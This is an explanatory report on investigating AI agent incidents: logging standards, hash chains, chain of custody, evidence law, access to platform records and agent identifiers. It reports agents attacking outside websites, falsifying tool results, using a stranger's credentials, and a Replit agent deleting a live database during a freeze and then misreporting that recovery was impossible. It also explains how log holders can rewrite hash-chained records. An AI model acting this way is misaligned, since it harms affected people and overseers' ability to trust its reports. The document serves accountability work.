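Sharif deliberately keeps raw inputs and outputs out of the log to protect privacy, and stores their hashes instead. If AISI had kept only such a log of the myNetwork attack, it would show that the agent used a tool to post something, but not the text or the plan behind it. An operator may store the full text in a separate system, but investigators can then read it only for as long as that system keeps it. Without the text, the hash can only confirm a copy found elsewhere, and only if the investigator can rebuild what the agent sent, character for character.

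### Recording the whole conversation

The log format proposed by Birkholz and colleagues keeps the text of five kinds of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. It records everything the agent sent in a tool call and everything that came back, so if GitHub's reply contained the commit hash, the log would too. Operators can convert existing logs from tools such as Claude Code and Codex into this format.

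The names of the model and its provider are required, but the time of each entry and the identifier that links a tool call to its result are optional. A log could omit both and still be valid, but an investigator would then have to estimate the times, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI.

Reasoning can appear as plain text, but some providers encrypt it. An investigator needs the provider's help to read encrypted reasoning.

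The operator can sign the finished record, but a signature can't reveal changes made before signing. The recorder should therefore sign at regular checkpoints during a long run. If AISI had signed the log of its 34.5-hour run only at the end, anyone with access to the file would have had more than a day to alter the early entries without invalidating the signature.

This format is the better of the two for reconstruction because it can show what the agent wrote. It would be better still if it required timestamps, as Sharif does.

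### OpenTelemetry and the ISO/IEC standard

Many companies already use OpenTelemetry to log what their software does. It is an open-source project designed to help programmers find slow or failing parts of a system. It records each operation as a "span" with a start and end time, and groups the spans of one request into a trace. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens.

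By default, the conventions leave out prompts and outputs, though an operator can choose to record them. Operators also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A 10% sample is enough to find a slow database, but it would probably miss a single malicious push.

OpenTelemetry can attach a trace identifier to a request that goes to another company's server. If GitHub saved that identifier, an investigator could match GitHub's logs exactly with the sender's. But an outside platform has little reason to save it. According to Kühlewind, existing tracing and authorisation systems each record part of what happened, but there is no common way to connect these parts across organisations.

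| Item | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Hash, optional | Full text, optional | Full text if turned on |
| Model | Optional | Required | Normally included |
| Agent's identity | Required | No dedicated field | Optional |
| Tool call and result | Tool's name and hashes | Full text | Tool's name; full text if turned on |
| Human approval | Overrides and escalations only | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
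| Time of each action | Required | Optional | Included |
| Platform's record | No dedicated field | Only if the tool's result contains it | No dedicated field |
| Protection against edits | Hash chain, optional signature | Optional signature | None built in |

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are also working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. Birkholz and colleagues still described it as a draft at the end of August 2026. Sharif lists it as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, probably confusing it with ISO/IEC 5338.

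The ISO/IEC project covers all kinds of AI systems, from credit scoring to medical imaging, and its main purpose is to support an organisation's risk management. Such a general standard is unlikely to require agent-specific details such as a GitHub account name or a commit hash, so operators of agents will probably also need a more specific format.

### What a hash chain protects

A hash chain links log records much as Git links commits, so that each record's hash depends on the one before it:

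```
h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))
```

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_i is the hash stored with record i. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value such as zero. This example uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

| i | Record | h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 Session starts | 5b1e |
| 2 | 14:02 Agent runs tests: 3 failed | c07a |
| 3 | 14:05 Agent pushes commit 9c41e07 | 91d4 |
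| 4 | 14:06 Session ends | 3fe8 |

Suppose someone later changes "3 failed" to "3 passed". Anyone who recalculates the second hash will get a value, say 60bb, that doesn't match c07a. If the forger also replaces c07a with 60bb, the third hash no longer matches, because it depends on c07a. To remove every mismatch, the forger has to recalculate all the hashes from the second onwards, which changes the final hash from 3fe8 to something else.

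Whoever holds the log can do this in a fraction of a second, and the result looks valid. The forgery is detectable only if someone other than the log holder has a copy of 3fe8.

| What happened | Does the chain alone expose it? | Does an outside copy of 3fe8 expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited record 2 but not the hashes | Yes | Yes |
| The log's holder edited record 2 and recalculated the hashes | No | Yes |
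| Someone cut off records 3 and 4 | No | Yes |
| Record 2 was false from the start | No | No |
| The agent pushed a second commit that the recorder never logged | No | No |

The last two rows matter most for agents. A hash chain would have preserved the tool results that OpenAI's agents falsified without showing that they were false, and only an outside record such as GitHub's can reveal a missing push.

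An outside copy also protects only the records that existed when someone made it. An operator that sends out the latest hash every midnight can rewrite the day's records until then. *Agent Record* (2026), another individual draft, has an independent witness countersign the log's state at checkpoints.

Signatures make a log harder to rewrite for an attacker who can access it but not the private key, but they don't stop an operator that has access to both.

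Sharif's version of the chain stores each record's hash in the next record. The final record has no successor, so someone could change its duration, for example, and the chain would still pass verification. The operator should therefore sign the final record or send its hash to an outside party.

### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the systems after release and supervise their use.

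Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep these logs. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the high-risk uses. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk.

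These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Sharif's draft, which came out three weeks after the amendment took effect, still gives the old date.

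His compliance checklist also wrongly presents four items as general requirements of Article 12, including the period of each use and the people who verified a result. The Act requires these details only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify exactly what the log must contain. It doesn't require a hash chain or a signature for any high-risk system.

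The logging duties would almost certainly not have covered the agents in the 2026 incidents, even without the postponement. Most of the incidents happened before 2 August. More importantly, the agents were solving hacking exercises, looking up facts or improving a small language model, and none of these is a high-risk use.

The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether the exemption covers agents that reached the live internet. Anyone who argued that it doesn't would still have to show that the system was high-risk. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents, but that duty sets no minimum period for keeping a log of each action.

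From December 2027, the logging duties should cover an agent that screens job applicants. If that agent broke into an outside website while checking someone's employment history, its logs ought to help investigators. The duties would not usually cover a coding agent that did the same thing, although it may be able to do as much harm.

Six months is also short, and would not have been enough to preserve the evidence of Anthropic's January incident. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least 12 months, citing US federal rules that require keeping logs readily available for 12 months and in slower storage for another 18. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others.

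### Privacy, secrets and cost

The strongest objection to full logs is that they collect a lot of sensitive information in one place. Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts and tool results may contain personal data, passwords and confidential files. Logged reasoning can add information that the user never gave. An agent asked to reschedule several hospital appointments, for example, might write down a guess about the illness. Even folder names and program versions can help an attacker.

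Sharif proposes storing only hashes, but these protect less than he suggests. He writes that nobody can reverse the hash of the full content, which is true only if the text is long and unpredictable. An ordinary laptop can hash all 100 million eight-digit phone numbers within minutes and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the number before hashing prevents this.

A better approach is to keep the content and limit who can see it. Before saving an entry, the recorder can replace each password or access token with a consistent label, such as "token A". An investigator can then still tell whether two agents used the same token, which they would need to know in a case like AISI's, where several runs reused one account.

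Personal data is hard to handle in logs because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Slides from an IETF meeting in July 2026 propose removing a single reasoning entry that contains personal data and keeping the rest of the log. If one signature covers the whole log, removing an entry invalidates the signature. To avoid this, the recorder can hash each field separately, with a random value added, and sign the list of hashes. The operator can then delete one field's text and its random value, and anyone can still check the remaining fields.

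Sharif instead replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone", which gives the date of the deletion, the reason for it and the original record's hash, so the chain still passes verification. But the chain no longer protects the tombstone's other contents, so someone could change the time it gives for the original action. An operator could also remove an embarrassing record and give privacy as the reason. The tombstone would show that a record was missing, but outsiders couldn't check whether privacy was the real reason.

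To help with this, the operator can encrypt the full log and give the key to someone else, such as an outside auditor, who releases it only for an investigation. The operator's staff then can't browse users' conversations, and a thief who copies the files can't read them. The auditor should also hold a copy of the files in case the operator deletes them. Birkholz and colleagues add that someone should record who opened a log, when, on what legal basis and what they saw. These access records may also contain personal data.

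A sealed log is useless if the auditor loses the key, and waiting for permission to open it could slow the response to an attack in progress. Operators could reduce the delay by keeping the last few days of the log readable to their security staff. For an agent with internet access, sealing the full log is still much better than keeping only hashes, because investigators could not have answered most of the questions about the 2026 incidents from hashes alone.

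Cost is a weaker objection. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, and that hashing and signing each record takes about two milliseconds. His records leave out the full text, which takes far more space but is still affordable to store. A transcript of 10 million tokens is roughly 40 megabytes. Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 transcripts, and that many at this size would take about 52 gigabytes. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost about a dollar a month.

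Reading the logs is far more expensive, and that investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access. An operator has to pay for that analysis only if something goes wrong, but it has to keep the logs in case it does.

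## Chain of custody and legal access to records

Even a detailed log is of little use in court if nobody can show where it has been since the incident. Investigators therefore keep a chain of custody, the documented history of who collected, held, copied and altered each piece of evidence. They also need a legal way to obtain the records, and most of the powers to force a company to hand them over belong to governments.

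### Handling one transcript

Three guides cover most of the work. ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), an international standard, describes how to identify, collect, acquire and preserve digital evidence. Special Publication 800-86, from the US standards agency NIST, describes forensic work during security incidents. The Berkeley Protocol (2020), from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, covers investigations that use public online material.

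Suppose an operator agrees to hand over the transcript of one run, a file called run-12.jsonl. The investigator would do the following:

1. Identify the file. She notes its location, who controls it and which run it covers, and gives it a number, E-07.
2. Copy it from the place where the control program saved it, using an account that can read the file but not change it. To copy a whole disk, she would use a write blocker, which stops her computer from altering the disk.
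3. Hash the original and the copy, and check that the two hashes match.
4. Send the hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time. The service never sees the transcript. Its signature proves that the file existed by then, but not that the times inside the file are right.
5. Store the copy where neither the operator nor the agent can reach it.
6. Log every transfer.
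7. Analyse a second copy and leave the first one alone.

The log for this invented case might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Who | What happened | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Aug, 10:02 | Osei, investigator | Copied the file while a member of the operator's staff watched | 7c19e0 |
| 3 Aug, 10:09 | Osei | Obtained a signed timestamp | 7c19e0 |
| 3 Aug, 16:40 | Osei to Lind, evidence custodian | Handed over an encrypted drive | 7c19e0 |
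| 5 Aug, 09:15 | Lind | Made a working copy | 7c19e0 |
| 6 Aug, 11:30 | Osei | Replaced two passwords in the working copy with labels | e41d58 |

The last row has a new hash, which would be a problem if the log didn't also record who changed the copy and why.

Under ISO/IEC 27037, a second examiner should also be able to get the same result from the same evidence. This is difficult when an AI model does the analysis, since it may answer the same question differently each time. The investigator should save the prompt, the model's version and its full answer, and base conclusions on lines of the transcript that anyone can look up.

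The custody log begins when the investigator copies the file. If the file had already been on the operator's server for three weeks, the log would not show whether anyone changed it during that time. A hash chain could reveal changes made during part of those weeks if a copy of its latest hash had been stored outside the operator's control.

### Capturing a live web page

Investigators need more than a screenshot to preserve a web page as evidence. The Berkeley Protocol recommends saving the page's address, source code, full appearance, embedded media, metadata and context, along with a hash and a record of who collected the page and when.

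To preserve a GitHub comment, an investigator could first open the page without signing in, to see what the public sees. She would record the visit with a tool such as ArchiveWeb.page, which saves each request and server response in WARC, a standard archive format, so that others can replay the page in their own browsers. The recording includes only what her browser loads, so she has to open the comment's edit history and any collapsed replies while recording. GitHub's API would also give her the comment's raw text and the account's permanent ID number.

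Others still have to trust that she didn't alter this recording. The encrypted connection lets her browser verify that it is talking to GitHub, but it leaves no signature she could show anyone else, and she could have edited the file before hashing it. She should save the same page to the Wayback Machine within a few minutes, or have a colleague in another organisation record it separately. The colleague is the better choice if the page contains a working password or malware, because a public archive would spread it.

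### When the agent wrote the evidence

An agent under investigation may have written the records being used as evidence, and may still hold credentials that let it change them. The operator should cut off the agent's access before anyone makes copies, and the custody log should state which files the agent could write to and when that access ended. Lowenstein Sandler recommends checking whether each credential belongs to one system, one purpose and one owner, and whether anyone records its reuse. Without this check, revoking the credentials of the agent under investigation may leave another agent with access.

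When someone asks an agent to explain what it did, the answer is new evidence created that day. The investigator should save it separately, with the exact question. An incident from July 2025 shows how wrong such answers can be.

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent confessed at length when Lemkin questioned it. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (The Register, 2025) reports that the agent also told him the data could not be recovered because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later found that the rollback function worked.

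| What the agent said | How someone could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the live data | Replit's own records | Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
| It had ignored an instruction to ask first | The earlier conversation | Lemkin says he gave such instructions |
| It had panicked when queries returned nothing | The queries can be checked, but hardly the panic | Unknown |
| Rollback was impossible | Trying it | False |

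The agent may not have known what the rollback function could do, so it was not necessarily lying. But its confession made the rest of its account easier to believe. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known then what he knew now. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the error, reporting that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, and a few lines later reported that the chief executive said Replit had backups.

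Trying the rollback was the right test, but it could have destroyed evidence. According to text quoted by The Stack, apparently from Replit's documentation, a rollback also affects "AI conversation context". A customer who restored his data could lose his instructions and the agent's replies, so he should export the conversation and copy the damaged database before rolling back.

### Authentication in US federal courts

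US federal courts treat a record's authenticity separately from its reliability. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a record needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. A maintainer could meet this low bar by testifying that an email is the one she received. A party can authenticate a server log under Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that the process or system that generated it produces an accurate result.

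Since December 2017, a party has also been able to use a written certificate instead of a live witness.

| Rule | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 902(13) | A record that an electronic process or system generated | A GitHub engineer certifies that an access log came from GitHub's normal logging system |
| 902(14) | Data copied from a device, storage medium or file | The investigator certifies that her copy of run-12.jsonl has the same hash as the original |

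The party has to tell its opponent in writing before the trial and let them inspect the record and the certificate.

These certificates don't establish that a record's contents are true. According to a draft note from the committee that drafts the evidence rules, Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). An exact copy of one of the transcripts in which OpenAI's agents falsified a tool result could meet both rules, because the transcript is a genuine record from OpenAI's system. The opposing party would have to challenge its contents.

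Some lawyers think Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) confuses authenticity with reliability, since it treats a system's accuracy, which is a matter of reliability, as evidence of authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 to see what would follow if the rules committee abolished the rule. The committee's adviser warned that abolishing it could cause trouble for simple machine records.

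The hearsay rule keeps out many statements made outside court, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. According to Furman's report, the rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, since cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and an AI process can't be cross-examined. By that reasoning, the rule might not keep out an agent's confession like the one at Replit.

#### Pages from the Wayback Machine

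Several courts have ruled on archived web pages, and the outcome has mostly depended on whether someone could explain how the archive works. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a hacking case, the federal appeals court in New York approved the use of Wayback Machine pages after the Internet Archive's office manager testified about how the archive captures pages and compared the exhibits with its own copies. In *Novak v. Tucows* (2007), a trial court rejected pages that a litigant had printed himself and submitted without such testimony, and the same appeals court upheld that decision.

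A few trial judges have skipped this step by taking judicial notice of an archived page, which means accepting it as beyond reasonable question. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that the trial judge was wrong to do this.

An investigator should ask the Internet Archive for its standard affidavit. In it, the Internet Archive confirms that a printout matches its records and warns that the date in the page's URL applies to that file but not necessarily to others linked from it, so a page captured on 26 July may contain an image from another day. For a deleted GitHub post, a party relying on GH Archive would need a witness who can explain how GH Archive collects events, or a certificate from GitHub for GitHub's own record.

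### Proposed Rule 707 and fabricated evidence

Expert witnesses in federal court have to show that their methods are reliable. A party could try to avoid this by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert, but proposed Rule 707 would require the party to show that the system's method was reliable. The rule would apply to RAPTOR's conclusion that Adnan Khan had attacked Cline if it were offered this way, because such an opinion would normally need an expert. It probably wouldn't apply to the archived GitHub events behind the conclusion, because they are records, not opinions.

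The public could comment on the first version from August 2025 until 16 February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. Many commenters objected that "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence, but did not send it forward. Under the redraft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. A draft note suggests that judges also consider which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

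The redraft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. The committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Courts will probably have to apply the existing rules in any case about the 2026 incidents.

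The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. A party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence that it is one, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee sees little urgency, because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The draft covers AI-generated text as well as images and sound, so it might apply to a log that an agent had forged. A party who found the falsified tool results in OpenAI's transcripts would have a good argument that OpenAI should have to prove the disputed entries authentic.

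### Who can obtain a platform's records

Anyone can ask a platform for help. GitHub worked with AISI but could have refused. US law generally bars email and messaging providers from voluntarily disclosing the contents of private messages.

A US government body can require a provider to preserve records while it applies for a court order. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), as published by GovInfo, a provider that receives such a request must keep the records it already has for 90 days, and for another 90 if the request is renewed. The request doesn't need a judge's approval, and it doesn't require the provider to hand anything over. Civil liberties groups object to how easy these requests are to make, and the ACLU's *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* describes investigators using them on tens or hundreds of thousands of accounts just in case. GitLab, a rival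 of GitHub, offers to preserve records for law enforcement in official criminal investigations, according to its *Guidelines for Law Enforcement Requests*.

More private records require stronger legal demands. GitHub's *2016 Transparency Report* says that a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval, is enough to get the name, email address or IP address linked to an account. Access logs and private repositories require a court order or a warrant. People in civil lawsuits can also use some of these demands, but only about 3.1% of the requests that GitHub processed in 2019 were civil, according to its *2019 Transparency Report* (2020).

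A private litigant generally can't subpoena a provider for the contents of someone's messages, and has to get them from the account holder. This may be easier than usual with an agent's account, because the operator controls it and a court could probably order the operator to export the messages.

GitHub notifies users when someone requests their account information, unless a law or court order forbids it. If an agent uses the account, the notice may go to a mailbox that the agent reads. Investigators should cut off the agent's access before making the request, or ask the court for a secrecy order.

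Investigators outside the US have had to be patient. GitHub refers foreign governments to the US Justice Department, which decides whether to seek an order on their behalf. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation offers a faster route. It has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark, as McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* notes. Authorities in one member state can now send an order directly to a provider's representative in another, even if the provider is based outside the EU. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026), in *The EU’s E-Evidence Legal Framework*, explain the main terms:

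- The provider has 10 days to produce data, or 8 hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety.
- A preservation order lasts 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension.
- A prosecutor can order the release of subscriber details, but needs a judge's approval for message contents and most traffic data.
- Penalties for a provider that doesn't comply can reach 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

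These orders could have saved a lot of guesswork about the German wiki. Most of the posts came from Azure addresses, and Microsoft should know which customer was renting the machines behind them. A German prosecutor who suspected a crime could now demand that customer's name without going through a judge. The wiki's volunteers and the researchers who found the posts could not, because the orders are available only in criminal cases.

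Many member states were late to pass the laws that make providers appoint a representative, so an authority may not know where to send its order. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries on the day the regulation took effect.

| Route | What it can yield | Independent researcher | Person the agent harmed |
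|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Whatever the holder will and may share | Open, but the holder can refuse | Open, but the holder can refuse |
| US preservation request | Nothing yet; the provider keeps its records | Closed | Closed, except by persuading the authorities to act |
| US subpoena | Basic account details | Closed without a lawsuit | Open in a lawsuit |
| US court order | Access logs | Closed without a lawsuit | Sometimes open in a lawsuit |
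| US search warrant | Contents of messages and private repositories | Closed | Closed |
| EU e-Evidence order | Account details, traffic data and contents | Closed | Closed, except by persuading the authorities to act |

The EU regulation is better for an accused person, because authorities can issue an order on the accused's behalf. This could help someone whose account an agent had taken over.

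People harmed by an agent can also write to the operator, describe the claim they may bring and ask it to keep its records. An operator that expects a lawsuit in a US federal court must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, and the court can penalise it if evidence is lost because it failed to do so.

People in the EU and the UK can request the personal data that an organisation holds about them, and the organisation must normally respond within a month. The myNetwork maintainer could ask AISI for anything its agent wrote about him in the transcripts. AISI could withhold some of this under the law's exemptions. The right wouldn't give him access to the rest of the run, and it wouldn't help a researcher whom the agent never mentioned.

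### What regulators have asked for

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. On 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had sent both companies requests for information after finding that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

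*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. By early December the Commission was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. None of these reports establishes whether the Commission has asked for transcripts. Without them, it could hardly check the companies' own descriptions of what their agents did.

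The Act's research exemption may cover these tests, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission wins that argument, it may be able to use its powers under the Act to fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers and to demand access to a model to evaluate it. OpenAI would probably argue that the access power doesn't cover the research model it locked away after the attack, because that model was never on the market.

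Police may have a simpler route to records in the Hugging Face case. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so investigators could seek warrants without relying on the AI Act.

### Company-controlled and compulsory access

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary access. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues access eight days after it disclosed the attack. The Commission's requests became public almost three months after the disclosure, and the Commission has published no findings. The researchers also had the skills to work with millions of words of agent reasoning, skills that few regulators could match today.

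OpenAI set the terms of access, including what it could redact, and it could have refused to admit any researchers. A company with something serious to hide is the least likely to invite them, so the published investigations may make operators' behaviour look better than it is.

Compulsory access fixes this only if the authority knows what to ask for. A regulator that demanded every transcript about Hugging Face might have received OpenAI's first, incomplete selection, with a letter saying in good faith that the search was complete. It would do better to also demand a second record, such as the message board, and check the transcripts against it, as Wijk and colleagues did.

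Voluntary and compulsory access would work best together. Preserving the records is the most urgent compulsory step, because analysis can wait but a deleted log can't be recovered. The law could require operators to deposit a complete, encrypted copy of their records with a regulator or an independent custodian within a few days of discovering a serious incident. Invited researchers could then start work on the operator's terms, and the regulator could open the deposited copy if the researchers reported that something was missing.

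As with a sealed log, someone other than the custodian should hold the decryption key, especially since the copy might include working attack tools. The operator could still leave files out of the deposit, but it could not alter or delete the ones it had deposited.

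## Identifiers for AI agents

An agent identifier is a label, ideally backed by a cryptographic key, that shows a platform which agent or operator is acting. The researchers who found agents on the German wiki had to work out the operator from cloud addresses, usernames and visits to the site. Identifiers would spare later investigators some of this work.

### What an identifier can name

An identifier can name a model, a running instance of an agent, an operator or a user. In an invented example, a company called Harbor Tools runs a coding agent on another company's model. A customer, Maria Silva, asks the agent to answer bug reports on GitHub, and the agent posts a confidential list of clients there.

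| What the identifier names | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | example-model, June version | Might other agents running this model do the same? |
| Instance | Run 4471 | Which transcript covers the post, and what else did this run do? |
| Operator | Harbor Tools | Who holds the transcript and can stop the agent? |
| User | Maria Silva | Whose instructions was the agent following? |

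The operator and the instance are the most useful pair of identifiers for an investigator, because Harbor Tools can look up the model and the user in its own records. Showing only these two also keeps Maria's name off a public page. The model's name alone would help much less, since thousands of companies may use the same model.

One label can also combine several of these. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes an extension to OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with" buttons. Its example is a digital pass for an email assistant. The pass lists the model (gpt-4), the provider (openai.com), the instance and the user, and it lets the assistant read and draft emails and view a calendar, but not send anything. If the assistant did send an email, an investigator could see from the pass that it had exceeded its permissions.

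### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposed agent identifiers alongside live monitoring and activity logs. They left open which of an agent's outputs should carry the identifier, who should be able to see it, and whether it should name a particular agent or only show that some agent was involved. When an agent makes a payment, for example, the bank might see the identifier while the shop does not. They also suggested attaching an "agent card" with details such as the agent's goals, its tools and the people responsible for it.

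A few months later, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out a design for identifying single instances, each roughly equivalent to one chat session. The ID combines a label for the system with a label for the instance, as in "harbor-coder:4471". It can link to the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

An agent's ID is only useful if others can't fake it. Encrypting the connection prevents someone from altering the ID in transit, and a digital signature exposes an ID made up in another company's name. To stop people from attaching a genuine ID to their own agent, the operator has to tie the ID cryptographically to each output.

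Chan and colleagues illustrate the design with an agent that makes scam calls through sub-agents at several AI companies. The telephone company saves each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police could also trace IP addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time. IDs may be more useful than that to volunteers like those who searched for more wikis, who can't force a cloud company to name the customer behind an IP address but could read an ID on a public page.

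*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a website to check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has allowed the action. The design builds on OpenID Connect and on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password.

### How a signed web request works

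The most developed mechanism is Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is turning into a standard. The current draft is Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. It works like this:

1. The operator creates a private key and a public key. It publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own domain, in a file called a directory.
2. When the agent requests a web page, its software signs chosen parts of the request with the private key.
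3. The software adds three header lines to the request. One gives the directory's location, another lists what the signature covers, and the last holds the signature.
4. The website fetches the public key from the directory, or uses a copy it fetched earlier.
5. The website checks the signature against the request it received and makes sure that the signature has not expired.

A signed request might look like this, with invented names and shortened codes:

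```
GET /wiki/Sandbox HTTP/1.1
Host: wiki.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.harbor.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1785074531; expires=1785074831;
    keyid="poqk..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:jdq0...:
```

Here the signature covers the method (GET, a request to read), the website's name, the page, the directory's location, the key's fingerprint and the two times, which let the signature last five minutes. The website can find the signature valid, find it invalid, or be unable to tell because it couldn't get the key.

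One participant at an IETF meeting objected that anyone can copy a company's public key onto their own site (IETF, 2025). The current draft addresses this by requiring the agent to sign the directory's location. An impostor who copies Harbor Tools' key can't change the location in Harbor Tools' requests without invalidating the signature.

#### What the signature leaves out

The draft requires much less than the example includes. A signature may cover the website's name but not the page or the method, and it covers the text of a post only if the agent adds a hash of that text. Meunier and Major made the hash optional because most automated requests only read pages.

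For an investigator, though, the posts matter most. If an agent edited a wiki using a minimal signature, the signature would not prove which page it edited or what it wrote. The wiki's owner could copy the signature onto an invented edit and blame the agent. A website that accepts posts from agents should therefore require a signature that covers the page and a hash of the text. The draft lets a website refuse a request and ask for a new signature.

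A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent had permission to act, and it doesn't identify the model, the instance or the user. However, an operator can add its own header lines and sign those too. If Harbor Tools included the run number in these lines, an investigator could go straight from the website's log to the right transcript.

The draft also has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but websites may keep accepting it until they next refresh their copies of the directory. An investigator should ask the operator whether it has lost control of a key and, if so, when it removed that key.

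#### What the website should keep

To make a signed request useful as evidence later, the website needs to save:

- the method, the address and the full text of the request
- the three signature lines, exactly as they arrived
- the time of arrival and the result of the check
- the public key, with the address and time at which the website fetched it

An ordinary access log doesn't include the signature lines, so a small website would have to change its settings to record them. The website should also save the key, as with email signatures, in case the operator later removes it.

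A dishonest website owner could still make up a key and claim it came from Harbor Tools. An independent copy of the directory, such as one in the Wayback Machine, would show whether the key came from Harbor Tools.

### Delegation from a user to a sub-agent

Web Bot Auth mainly identifies operators. To show whom an agent acts for, developers use delegation tokens. A token is a signed statement that a service accepts as proof of permission. If Maria's agent starts a sub-agent to sort the bug reports, the two tokens might contain the following:

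| | Agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting | Run 4471 | Run 4471-b |
| On whose behalf | Maria Silva | Maria Silva |
| Who passed on the permission | Maria Silva | Run 4471 |
| What it may do | Read and answer bug reports | Read bug reports |
| Expires | 18:00 | 14:30 |

Each step should pass on the same permissions or fewer. The service checks the signatures and refuses any request outside the permissions, so it should reject an answer from run 4471-b. If the service saves the tokens, an investigator can trace any request from the sub-agent to run 4471 and Maria.

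The chain breaks when agents share credentials or inherit them.

| What happens | Who appears in the platform's log |
|---|---|
| Maria gives the agent her password | Maria |
| Run 4471 gives its own token to the sub-agent | Run 4471 |
| Harbor Tools gives all its agents one permanent key | Harbor Tools |
| An agent finds and uses a stranger's token, as agents did in AISI's tests | The stranger |

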